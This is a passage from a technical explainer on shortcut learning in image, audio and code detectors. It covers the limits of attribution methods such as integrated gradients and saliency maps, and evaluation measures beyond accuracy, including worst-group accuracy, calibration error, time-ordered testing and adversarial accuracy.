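*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a similar finding in medicine. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Detectors trained on such data did very well on held-out X-rays but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Attribution maps highlighted some areas inside the lungs, but also text markers and the edges of the image, which cannot show the disease. Like the pneumonia detectors discussed earlier, these detectors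 could use signs of where an X-ray came from to predict the diagnosis.

### Confident verdicts from 5% of the pixels

The clues in those cases made sense once someone had pointed them out. In 2021, Carter, Jain and colleagues found clues that people could not interpret at all (*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*). They tested three types of network trained on CIFAR-10, searching for sufficient input subsets, which are sets of pixels that are enough on their own for a network to reach the same answer. On average, the networks needed less than 5% of an image's pixels to do this with 99% confidence.

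The team then kept the 5% of pixels in each test image that backward selection had masked last, and set the rest to zero.

| Who classified the images | All pixels | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three types of network | 93–95% | 92–95% | 10% |
| People | about 94% | 19% | not tested |

Random guessing among ten categories would be right about 10% of the time. The human accuracy for the selected pixels comes from four people who each classified 100 images, and the accuracy for whole images comes from an earlier test.

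The pixels that were enough for one network to classify an image were usually not enough for another. One copy of ResNet18, a standard network, was about 95% accurate on its own selected pixels, while a second copy trained from different random weights was only 26% accurate on the same pixels. The copies had apparently learned to use different patterns, which fits the earlier finding that networks with equal scores can follow different rules.

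To test whether the patterns were real features of the benchmark, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. These networks reached 92–95% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. The researchers concluded that CIFAR-10 contains statistical signals that are enough for high accuracy but mean nothing to people. However, the original network's prediction determined which pixels remained, so their arrangement may itself have revealed the category and accounted for part of the accuracy.

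On ImageNet, the researchers used a faster search that masks many pixels at once. The Inception v3 network needed, on average, about 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the image borders. In a pizza image, they were concentrated on the rim of the plate and the table, and in a traffic light image, they were in the sky.

On CIFAR-10, misclassified images also had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images and should have needed more pixels to reach the same threshold. Relying on a few scattered pixels may therefore cause errors in practice, though this correlation does not prove it.

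### Silence in recordings of speech

*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that detectors of fake speech can use the length of the silence at the beginning and end of a recording as a shortcut. In ASVspoof 2019, a benchmark of real and synthetic speech that researchers have used to train and test many audio detectors, these silences were much longer in the real recordings than in many of the fakes. Developers of speech generators usually trim the silence from their training data, so the generators produce speech without it.

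The team trained a small network on only the length of the silence at the start of each recording, without giving it any speech. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags.

They then tested whether full detectors used the same clue. One detector, trained on the original recordings, had an equal error rate of 7.4% on the original test data and 35.3% after the team trimmed the silence from that data. In a separate comparison, three detectors had error rates of 6–8% when the training and test data both included the silence, and 26–27% when the team removed it from both.

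Trimming the silence from only the test data shows how much an existing detector depends on it, although some of the drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar format. Trimming the training data as well shows how much useful evidence a detector of that type can find without the silence. The error rates of 26–27% are far better than guessing, so the speech itself contained some evidence, but most of the benchmark performance had depended on the silence.

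Müller and colleagues object to detectors using the *length* of the silence, which depends on how someone prepared the files. The sound within the silence could still be a legitimate clue, because a real recording contains faint background noise that a generator may fail to imitate.

The problem persists in newer detectors. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a small classifier on the output of each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a large pretrained speech model. When they trimmed silence from only the test recordings, the equal error rate rose by between 6.3 and 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. The error rate rose by 17 to 24 points for fakes from one speech generator but fell slightly for fakes from another.

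In some cases, repeating the test with stricter definitions of silence changed which layer gave the best benchmark results. Trimming at those settings may also remove quiet speech, which makes the change harder to interpret. This is a general difficulty with masking, since a drop in performance can mean that the mask removed either a shortcut or genuine evidence.

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) tried to separate reliance on shortcuts from reliance on traces of synthesis. They argue that adding silence or noise before or after the speech leaves those traces intact, so any drop in performance points to a shortcut. Filtering out some frequencies is a more ambiguous test because it may hide the traces. Four seconds of added silence or noise raised one detector's weighted error, which combines misses and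 false alarms, from 0.004 to roughly 0.2 or more. Another detector was affected more by removing certain frequencies, so silence isn't the main weakness of every detector.

The organisers of the newer ASVspoof 5 benchmark trimmed the silence from its test data but not from its training data. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports that most of the training clips begin with speech immediately, and that those with a delay are either real or generated by just two of the attack types. When Rubio and colleagues combined this training data with that of ASVspoof 2019, silence separated the real clips from the fakes even more clearly than before. A developer who added the newer data to make a detector more robust could therefore make it rely more on silence.

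## When do explanations of a detector mislead?

When an explanation attributes a verdict to only a small part of the input, a developer cannot safely conclude that the detector ignores the rest or that it is unreliable. A part with no attribution can still determine the verdict, and a detector can be right to use very little of its input.

### Low attribution does not mean no effect

With integrated gradients, the choice of reference input can take all the credit away from a feature that matters. In the earlier example, f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (2, 3), each feature received 3 when the reference input was (0, 0). With (0, 3) as the reference input, the calculation changes:

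1. The points on the line are (2α, 3), so only x₁ moves.
2. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 3 all along the line. The attribution of x₁ is 2 × 3 = 6.
3. x₂ is 3 at both ends of the line, so its attribution is (3 − 3) times the average gradient, which is 0.

The attributions still add up to the correct total of 6, so the usual check would not reveal a problem. But setting x₂ to zero would lower the output from 6 to 0, as before. x₂ receives no credit only because it has the same value in the input and the reference input.

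Likewise, if the reference input is a black picture, every black pixel receives zero credit, even if the detector recognises the object by its dark shape. In the studies of MalConv, using a file of zeros as the reference input would have given no credit to any padding byte that was zero.

Masking one part at a time can miss redundant clues. Suppose a deepfake detector flags a video if it finds either a visible edge around the face or a mismatch between the lips and the sound. If a fake has both, the detector will still flag it when only one is masked, so neither clue will appear to matter.

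| Cues left in the video | Detector's output |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the edge | 1 |
| Only the mismatch | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

A developer who masks one cue at a time sees only the first three rows, although the verdict depends entirely on the two cues together. Testing every combination works for two cues, but an input with 20 parts has more than a million combinations, so developers usually have to test a sample.

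### Using little of the input can be correct

A program that checks whether a file is a JPEG image can be very reliable while reading only the first few bytes. Every JPEG file begins with the same marker, because other software needs it to recognise the format. A hospital's tag on an X-ray is also a tiny part of the input, but its relation to the diagnosis can disappear at another hospital.

The feature a detector relies on must have the same relation to the label wherever people use the detector. An attribution cannot show that it does, because it describes one detector's response to one input. Developers need data from other settings, or a good reason to expect the relation to hold there. Even a heat map that covers the whole image does not rule out a shortcut, because some shortcuts, such as compression patterns, can appear everywhere in it.

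### Heat maps from untrained networks

A heat map can also look sensible without describing the detector. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that there is no true attribution to compare it with. Researchers therefore look for properties that any useful explanation should have.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) starts from the fact that a network's weights contain everything it has learned. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, an explanation of the network should change. For example, the gradient of the linear function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. But an edge detector would draw the same outline of a dog whatever the network had learned, and a person might take that outline as a sign that the network had recognised the dog.

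One test compared a network's attribution maps before and after its weights were randomised, either all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from one layer to the next. A second test compared the maps from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise its training data. According to a review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights or its training data, so they would be useless for finding out what a detector had learned.

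*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that the problem does not affect every method. All the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was random. Other researchers have counted integrated gradients among the methods that fail. The findings may differ because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference input. This can leave the picture's outline visible even when the gradients are random, and the result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

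Some newer models produce maps that pass the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed so that its explanations refer to separate patches of the picture. The classifier's maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method that produced random noise would also pass.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested input gradients as explanations on images where they knew which part determined the class. Each image had a handwritten digit that determined the class and a fixed pattern that carried no information about it, placed one above the other in random order. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both. They attribute this to "feature leakage", in which the gradients for one image also highlight places where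 the digit appears in other images, and they proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the task.

A high attribution can be as misleading as a low one. The gradients of networks trained to resist adversarial attacks highlighted only the digit, so how good an explanation is depends on the network as well as the method used to produce it.

### Problems with the tests

Some tests of explanation methods can make a weakness of the network look like a fault in the method. One common test adds slight noise to an input and checks whether the explanation stays the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the noise may also change the network's answer, in which case the explanation should change too. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the altered images with noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06,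 although the images still looked much like the original. The researchers therefore propose comparing explanations only for similar inputs that receive nearly the same output score.

Another common approach keeps only the parts of a heat map above a cut-off and scores the resulting mask. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that the choice of cut-off alone can shift comparisons between methods by more than 200 percentage points. Published rankings that rely on a single cut-off are therefore weak grounds for choosing an explanation method. The paper's alternative does not rely on a single cut-off.

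### Can explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

Explanations exposed the source tag on the horse photographs and the text markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, but in both cases the clue was visible and researchers happened to look at images that contained it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested the harder case in which nobody knows what to look for.

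They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every image of one class, so that networks would learn it as a shortcut. To check for this, they added the same feature to images of other classes. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this changed its prediction to the marked class for more than 85% of those images, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

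They then compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The scores below measure visual similarity. The team treats 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method and task | Network that relies on the tag | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
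| Integrated gradients, dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation, hand X-rays | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Guided backpropagation, knee X-rays | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Guided backpropagation, dogs | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, often almost as strongly, when the network did not. A developer who saw the map for the normal dog classifier would probably have wrongly concluded that it had learned the shortcut. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone who knew about it.

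On images without the tag, integrated gradients produced only weakly similar maps for the two kinds of network, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. That difference would be of little use in practice, because a developer usually has one network and no normal copy to compare it with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. Half the groups received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows median ratings on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

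| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how strongly the output depends on a user-chosen concept, such as stripes. The explanations made people more doubtful about the shortcut model, but only the group that had a warning and used TCAV clearly rejected it. Seeing influential training images lowered people's ratings of the normal model as much as their ratings of the shortcut model.

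These experiments covered only images and three families of explanation methods. Within those limits, they suggest that explanations are more useful for checking for a suspected shortcut than for discovering a new one. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who suspect a visible shortcut to choose inputs that contain it and explain the model's output for the class linked to that shortcut.

### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

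Better algorithms may not remove these failures entirely. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete, meaning the attributions add up to the right total, and linear, meaning the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages over combinations of features. The paper proves that, for classes of models as rich as neural networks, any such method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including when it is used to identify shortcuts or predict the effect of small changes to the input.

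A simpler case than the paper's proof shows the difficulty. Each function below has one feature, x, and equals 0 at the reference input x = 0 and 1 at the real input x = 1. Completeness therefore requires the attribution of x to be 1 in every case.

| Function | Attribution of x | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2x − x² | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | 0.88 |

A slight increase in x raises the first output, barely changes the second and lowers the third. The attribution describes the whole path from the reference input, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases. Running the function once more, at x = 1.1, shows the effect of the increase. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once someone has defined exactly what they want to know, repeatedly running the model on chosen inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods.

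The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are uninformative about a typical detector. Attributions can be useful, since researchers have used them to find shortcuts in real data.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two features nearly always occur together, and retraining produces two equally accurate detectors, one relying mostly on the first feature and the other mostly on the second. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each detector, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied. The researchers verified the four-line proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

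A developer could avoid the contradiction by reporting the two clues as tied, or by explaining only the detector in use. But an explanation of the old detector may no longer apply after any retraining.

### Detectors of software vulnerabilities

Vulnerability detectors examine source code for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Some datasets mark the lines that cause each flaw, so researchers can compare an explanation with a known answer. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied ten explanation methods to seven detectors, using both standard test programs and code from real projects.

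The study measured explanations by fidelity and line coverage. Fidelity is how much the detector's output changes when the parts highlighted by the explanation are masked. Line coverage is the share of known vulnerability-related lines that the explanation includes. For one combination of detector and explanation method on the test programs, fidelity ranged from 74% to 92%, but coverage of the lines that trigger the flaw ranged from 7% to 64%. Across the study, explanations with higher fidelity did not reliably have better coverage.

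When an explanation points to irrelevant code, it may be correctly showing that the detector relied on that code. Cheng and colleagues tested detectors more directly by masking small random pieces of programs that the detectors had correctly flagged, and collecting the cases in which the verdict changed to "safe". Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of the maskings that changed the verdict touched none of the lines that trigger or fix the flaw. Most random maskings miss those few lines anyway, so the percentages exaggerate the importance of the other code, but in each of these cases masking unrelated code did change the verdict.

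The team also repaired flawed programs by hand in ways that did not appear in the training data. For example, if a program copied 100 characters into a space meant for 50, the usual repair in the dataset enlarged the space, while a new repair might copy fewer characters. The detectors correctly judged only 10% to 32% of the newly repaired programs, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for programs with the usual repairs. They had apparently learned what repairs in the dataset looked like rather than what made code safe.

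One detector, DeepWuKong, replaces variable names with numbered labels before it examines the code. In one example, renumbering the variables made it misclassify both the flawed program and the repaired one. Neither this test nor the one with new repairs uses an explanation method, so their results can't be due to a bad explanation. None of the detectors was based on a large language model, so the figures may not apply to newer tools.

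### Changing the image to test the detector

An intervention changes one part of the input to test whether the detector's verdict changes. Masking is a crude intervention because covering parts of an image with grey squares or deleting code creates inputs unlike those the detector was built for. A better intervention changes the suspected clue but keeps the input realistic. It needs no reference input or rule for dividing up credit.

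Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, used this approach to study inpainting, in which an AI model fills in a selected region of a photograph. Most inpainting tools pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, which removes some fine detail even outside that region. A detector could therefore recognise an edited picture from the new content or from the loss of detail elsewhere.

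To separate the two, the team made different versions of the same pictures and gave them to Corvi2023, a detector that looks for frequency patterns.

| Version of the picture | Synthetic content | Autoencoder trace outside the edited region | Share flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Photograph passed only through the autoencoder | No | Yes | 91% |
| Ordinary inpainted picture | Yes | Yes | 89% |
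| Inpainted picture with real content put back in the edited region | No | Yes | 88% |

The second row contains no synthetic content, yet the detector flagged almost every picture. Replacing the synthetic content with real content changed the flagging rate by only one point.

That one-point change does not by itself show that the detector ignores synthetic content. If the detector flagged a picture for either clue, removing one would also have had no effect, as in the deepfake example above. The team therefore also tested pictures that contained the synthetic content but had no trace of the autoencoder elsewhere. The detector flagged only 11% of them, so its verdict depended mainly on the trace rather than the synthetic content.

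These last pictures might have confused the detector simply because they were unusual. To check, Nebioglu and colleagues showed it the edited region and the surrounding area separately. Its accuracy on the edited region was about 75% whether or not the rest of the original picture had carried the trace. On the surrounding area, its accuracy was 95% with the trace and 56% without it. The drop in accuracy therefore came from the missing trace, as the explanation predicts.

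The trace is evidence that an image generator's software has processed a picture, and it can help identify wholly synthetic images. It becomes a shortcut when a detector uses it to judge whether someone changed what a photograph shows, because the trace and the change do not always occur together.

The team tested 14 detectors and two commercial services. The more accurate a detector was on ordinary inpainted pictures, the more accuracy it generally lost when only the edited region carried evidence (rank correlation 0.95). One reason is that weak detectors had little accuracy to lose. UnivFD stayed at 55%, while B-Free fell from 97% to 81% and was still much better. But 81% is an average, and B-Free was only 56% accurate on pictures where the edit covered no more than a fifth of the image, which made up about three quarters of the collection.

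The effect also varied by detector. Another detector, DDA, flagged 94% of unedited photographs after they passed through the autoencoder, while C2P-CLIP flagged 68% and SPAI flagged 61%. Putting real content back changed the rate by only one or two percentage points for four of the six detectors in this comparison. The content affected B-Free and SPAI more, but the trace still influenced their verdicts about twice as much as the content did.

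The study covers inpainting tools that use an autoencoder, and its main collection comes from three fairly old ones. Tests with two newer models gave similar results, but the team could not run the same experiment on closed commercial tools because these do not show exactly which pixels they edited. Many of the detectors were built to recognise wholly synthetic images, so their failure on small edits is weak evidence of how well they do that job.

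## What should be measured besides accuracy?

Hyatt and Lee call validation accuracy "necessary, but not sufficient" and propose three additional measurements. The first is a model's confidence on out-of-distribution data. A face recognition system can only answer with a face it knows, so when it is shown a picture of something else, its confidence should at least be low. The second is explainability, meaning whether a specialist can understand why the model gives its answers, and the third is resistance to adversarial attacks. Developers would set minimum standards for all of these in advance, and redesign and retrain any model that failed to meet them.

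*Beyond Validation Accuracy* (2019), a companion study by the same two researchers, tested this on notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. Some of their networks had identical validation accuracy but differed by up to a factor of five on the other measures. Ensembles, which combine several networks, and single networks with many parallel branches did better than simpler models. The factor of five is the largest difference they found, and the task was easy, so it may not be typical of real detectors.

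### Are the three related?

Hyatt and Lee also claim that the three properties are related. They argue that explainable models tend to divide the possible inputs in a reasonable way, so small changes are less likely to push an input across a boundary. If so, a developer could save money by optimising for the cheapest measure early on and checking the others later.

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) provides the most direct support. Its training method makes a network resist small changes to both ordinary and unrelated images, and the paper also reports better confidence estimates and clearer explanations. But because the method targets both attacks and unfamiliar images, the result doesn't show that better resistance to attacks would improve how a network handles unfamiliar images, or the reverse.

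In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 image classifiers on nine measures. They found no statistically significant correlation between resistance to attacks and either calibration or relative accuracy on corrupted images or images in new styles, such as sketches. Resistance to attacks was positively correlated with object focus, which is how little a classifier relies on the background. However, training 11 models to resist attacks left their average object focus almost unchanged, at 0.93 instead of 0.94.

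In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tested whether robust networks have more faithful explanations, meaning ones that identify what the network really uses. They compared an ordinary network with one trained on noisy images and one that represents its weights as probability distributions. The robust networks' explanations were not consistently more faithful across six attribution methods and four datasets. Earlier work had found that robust networks produce heat maps that look more sensible to people, but that doesn't show that the heat maps are faithful. The study did not include networks trained against adversarial attacks.

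There is also some evidence against the idea that attack-resistant models draw reasonable boundaries. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of attack-resistant classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Seventeen other attack-resistant classifiers, tested on the same pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more resistant of the 17 did not agree measurably more often with people. The experiment included no ordinary classifiers, so attack-resistant ones could still have more human-like boundaries.

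The relation may also depend on the type of data. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), training against attacks often makes the features of image classifiers easier to interpret, but can make explanations less faithful for other types of data. The three properties overlap, but a developer who measures one can't assume the others.

### Worst-group accuracy

An average can hide a group of inputs on which a detector does badly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

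worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups *g* of (correct answers in *g* / items in *g*)

Suppose a detector is 99% accurate on 95% of cases and 60% accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.05%

and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, report nearly the same figures for a real network. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. An ordinary network reached about 97% on average but only 60% on the worst combination of bird and background.

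Someone has to define the groups before testing, so the measure cannot reveal a weakness that nobody thought to look for. Small groups also give imprecise results. In a test of 10,000 items, the group in the example would have 500, and the margin of error for its accuracy would be about 6 points by Hoeffding's inequality. With many small groups, one will look bad by chance. If a detector is exactly 90% accurate on each of 20 groups of 50 items, its lowest score will typically be about 82%.

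### Accuracy under corruption

To measure accuracy under corruption, developers blur, compress or otherwise degrade the test items and average the results over every type and strength of damage. Hesse and colleagues divide this average by the accuracy on undamaged images:

relative corruption robustness = average accuracy on corrupted items / accuracy on clean items

Dividing a model's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones shows how much of its accuracy it keeps, but this ratio can favour a weaker model. A classifier that falls from 80% to 56% scores 0.70, while one that falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.80, even though the first still gets more of the corrupted images right. Developers should therefore report the accuracies as well as the ratio.

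A robustness test covers only the kinds of image damage its designers included, and a good average can hide a failure on one of them. Damage can also raise one of a detector's two error rates while lowering the other. For example, blurring made AEROBLADE flag far more real photographs as generated, so a test that corrupted only the generated images would not have revealed this.

### Time-ordered testing

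If a malware collection is split at random into training and test sets, a detector can learn from programs newer than those it is tested on. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) set stricter rules in *TESSERACT*. All training programs must be older than all test programs. Within each period, the malicious and harmless programs must be equally recent, because otherwise a detector could tell them apart by signs of their age. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware.

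They summarise the results with the area under time (AUT), which averages a score over successive periods:

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, for *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Here *f*(*k*) is the score in period *k*, and *N* is the number of periods. If a detector's F1 scores in four successive quarters are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, the averages of neighbouring quarters are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the AUT is their mean, 0.70. When the team tested three existing Android malware detectors over two years, their AUTs for F1 ranged from about 0.3 to 0.65, although published F1 scores had reached 0.99.

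Reports should always give the AUT alongside the score for each period, because a detector that scored a steady 0.70 would have the same AUT as the declining one above. Time-ordered testing needs reliable dates, and past changes may be slower or faster than future ones. Leave-one-dataset-out is a related test that holds back a data source from training instead of a time period.

### True positive rate at a low false positive rate

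The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. Developers who can tolerate only a few false alarms can instead fix the highest acceptable false positive rate, α, and report how many real cases the detector catches:

TPR at α = highest true positive rate at any threshold where the false positive rate ≤ α

Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of malicious files at a low false positive rate. Suppose Detector A scores half of the malicious files above every harmless file, and scores the other half no differently from harmless files. Its AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Detector B scores a quarter of the harmless files above every malicious file and the rest below every malicious file, so its AUC is also 0.75. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches just over half of the malicious files and B catches none.

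The right limit on the false positive rate, α, depends on the base rate, and testing a very low limit requires many harmless items. Even if a detector raises no false alarms, the test needs about 3,000 harmless items to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%.

The threshold can also stop working on new data, as AEROBLADE's did on blurred photographs. A developer should therefore test on new data with the original threshold and report both error rates.

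### Expected calibration error

Suppose a detector reports 99% confidence on each of 1,000 images from a new source but classifies only 600 correctly. Its confidence is 39 percentage points higher than its accuracy of 60%. A user who trusted the reported confidence would expect 10 errors, but the detector made 400.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin and weight it by the bin's share of predictions:

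ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × | accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b* |

Here *n*_b is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *n* is the total. If all 1,000 images fall into one bin, the ECE is 0.39.

This average can hide poor calibration in a small group of cases. If the earlier detector with 97.05% overall accuracy were 99% confident about every case, its overall ECE would be only 1.95 points, even though the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 39 points for the difficult 5% of cases. Overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin also cancel out.

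A detector can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If half of the test images are AI-generated, a program that always answers "AI-generated" with 50% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. A low ECE on benchmark data also may not hold for images from a new source, so developers need to measure it there as well.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A detector could avoid some errors by refusing to judge inputs unlike its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the model's highest class probability as a sign of familiarity. A common measure of success is the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, often written FPR95. The developer sets the familiarity threshold τ so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then counts how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts:

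FPR95 = share of unfamiliar inputs with a familiarity score ≥ τ

Here a "false positive" is an unfamiliar input that the system treats as familiar, not a false alarm about a deepfake or a disease. An FPR95 of 30% means that the system would treat 30% of unfamiliar inputs as familiar and judge them anyway.

The result of testing on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on which ones the developer chooses. For a system that reads chest X-rays, holiday photographs are much easier to reject than X-rays from another hospital. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2023) includes both objects from unknown categories and images designed to cause confident wrong answers. A model may handle one kind well and the other badly.

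A detector that rejected everything unfamiliar would also reject inputs it could classify correctly, because not every change in the data harms performance (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025). For example, an image detector may work well on pictures from a new generator. Developers should therefore also measure the share of inputs the detector accepts and its accuracy on them.

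### Accuracy under worst-case changes

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test items that a model classifies correctly under every change of a permitted size:

adversarial accuracy = share of items for which *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε

Here *f* is the model, *x* the input, *y* the correct label and δ the change to each pixel. A common limit is ε = 4/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

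Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers usually run an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, brings the image back within the permitted limit and repeats. An attack can miss a harmful change, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted changes. Swin-L, one of the classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used, was 79.7% accurate on unaltered images, 63.9% after 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

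The limit on pixel changes suits image detectors but not every kind of detector. Someone who wants to hide malware can add thousands of bytes to a file without changing what the program does. A useful test for a malware detector would therefore allow changes of any size, as long as the program still does the same thing.

### Scores for explanations

Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber (2020), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, propose a score called ObAlEx for how well an explanation of an image classifier matches the object in the picture:

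ObAlEx = Σ *a*_ij *b*_ij / Σ *b*_ij

For each pixel, *a* is 1 inside the object and 0 outside it, and *b* is the pixel's importance in the explanation, from 0 to 1. If the importance values add up to 10 across the image and to 7 inside the object, the score is 0.7.

The team retrained different layers of a network to distinguish dogs from cats. Its accuracy stayed about the same over ten rounds of training, but its ObAlEx score rose when they retrained the later layers. A developer watching only accuracy would have seen no reason to continue retraining. In another experiment, with 101 kinds of object, they replaced the backgrounds of the training images with random pixels. This raised the score but lowered accuracy, so the network had probably been using the background to classify the images.

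The ObAlEx score requires an outline of the object in every image. It should also be compared with chance, because a random heat map will score about 0.9 if the object fills 90% of the picture. More fundamentally, ObAlEx assumes that the evidence lies within the object. That is reasonable for recognizing dogs, but an image generator can leave traces anywhere in a picture. The score also depends on the accuracy of the explanation method, so a misleading heat map can get a high score.

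Tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results. A deletion test removes the pixels with the highest attributions first and checks how quickly accuracy falls, while an insertion test starts with an empty image and restores those pixels first. Nielsen and colleagues found that the two tests ranked attribution methods in nearly opposite orders. For all three of their CIFAR-10 networks, integrated gradients came first or second on deletion and fifth or last on insertion. Grad-CAM came fifth or last on deletion and first on insertion.

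One proposed test repeatedly adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image and measures how fast accuracy falls. This avoids deleting pixels, but it probably favours plain gradients, which also measure the effect of small changes. Hesse and colleagues measure object focus without an explanation method. They replace an image's background with one from another category and measure the loss of accuracy, which is an intervention of the kind described in the previous section.

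### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Improving one measure can make another worse. The longest-running dispute is over whether a model that resists attacks must be less accurate on ordinary data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that it must in a simple setting. The following numbers illustrate their argument:

1. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time.
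2. There are also 10,000 weak features. Each has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other.
3. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, so a rule based on that average is 99.9% accurate.
4. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the average from +0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The rule is now almost always wrong.
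5. The same attacker can't reverse the strong feature, so a rule that uses only that feature stays at 95%.

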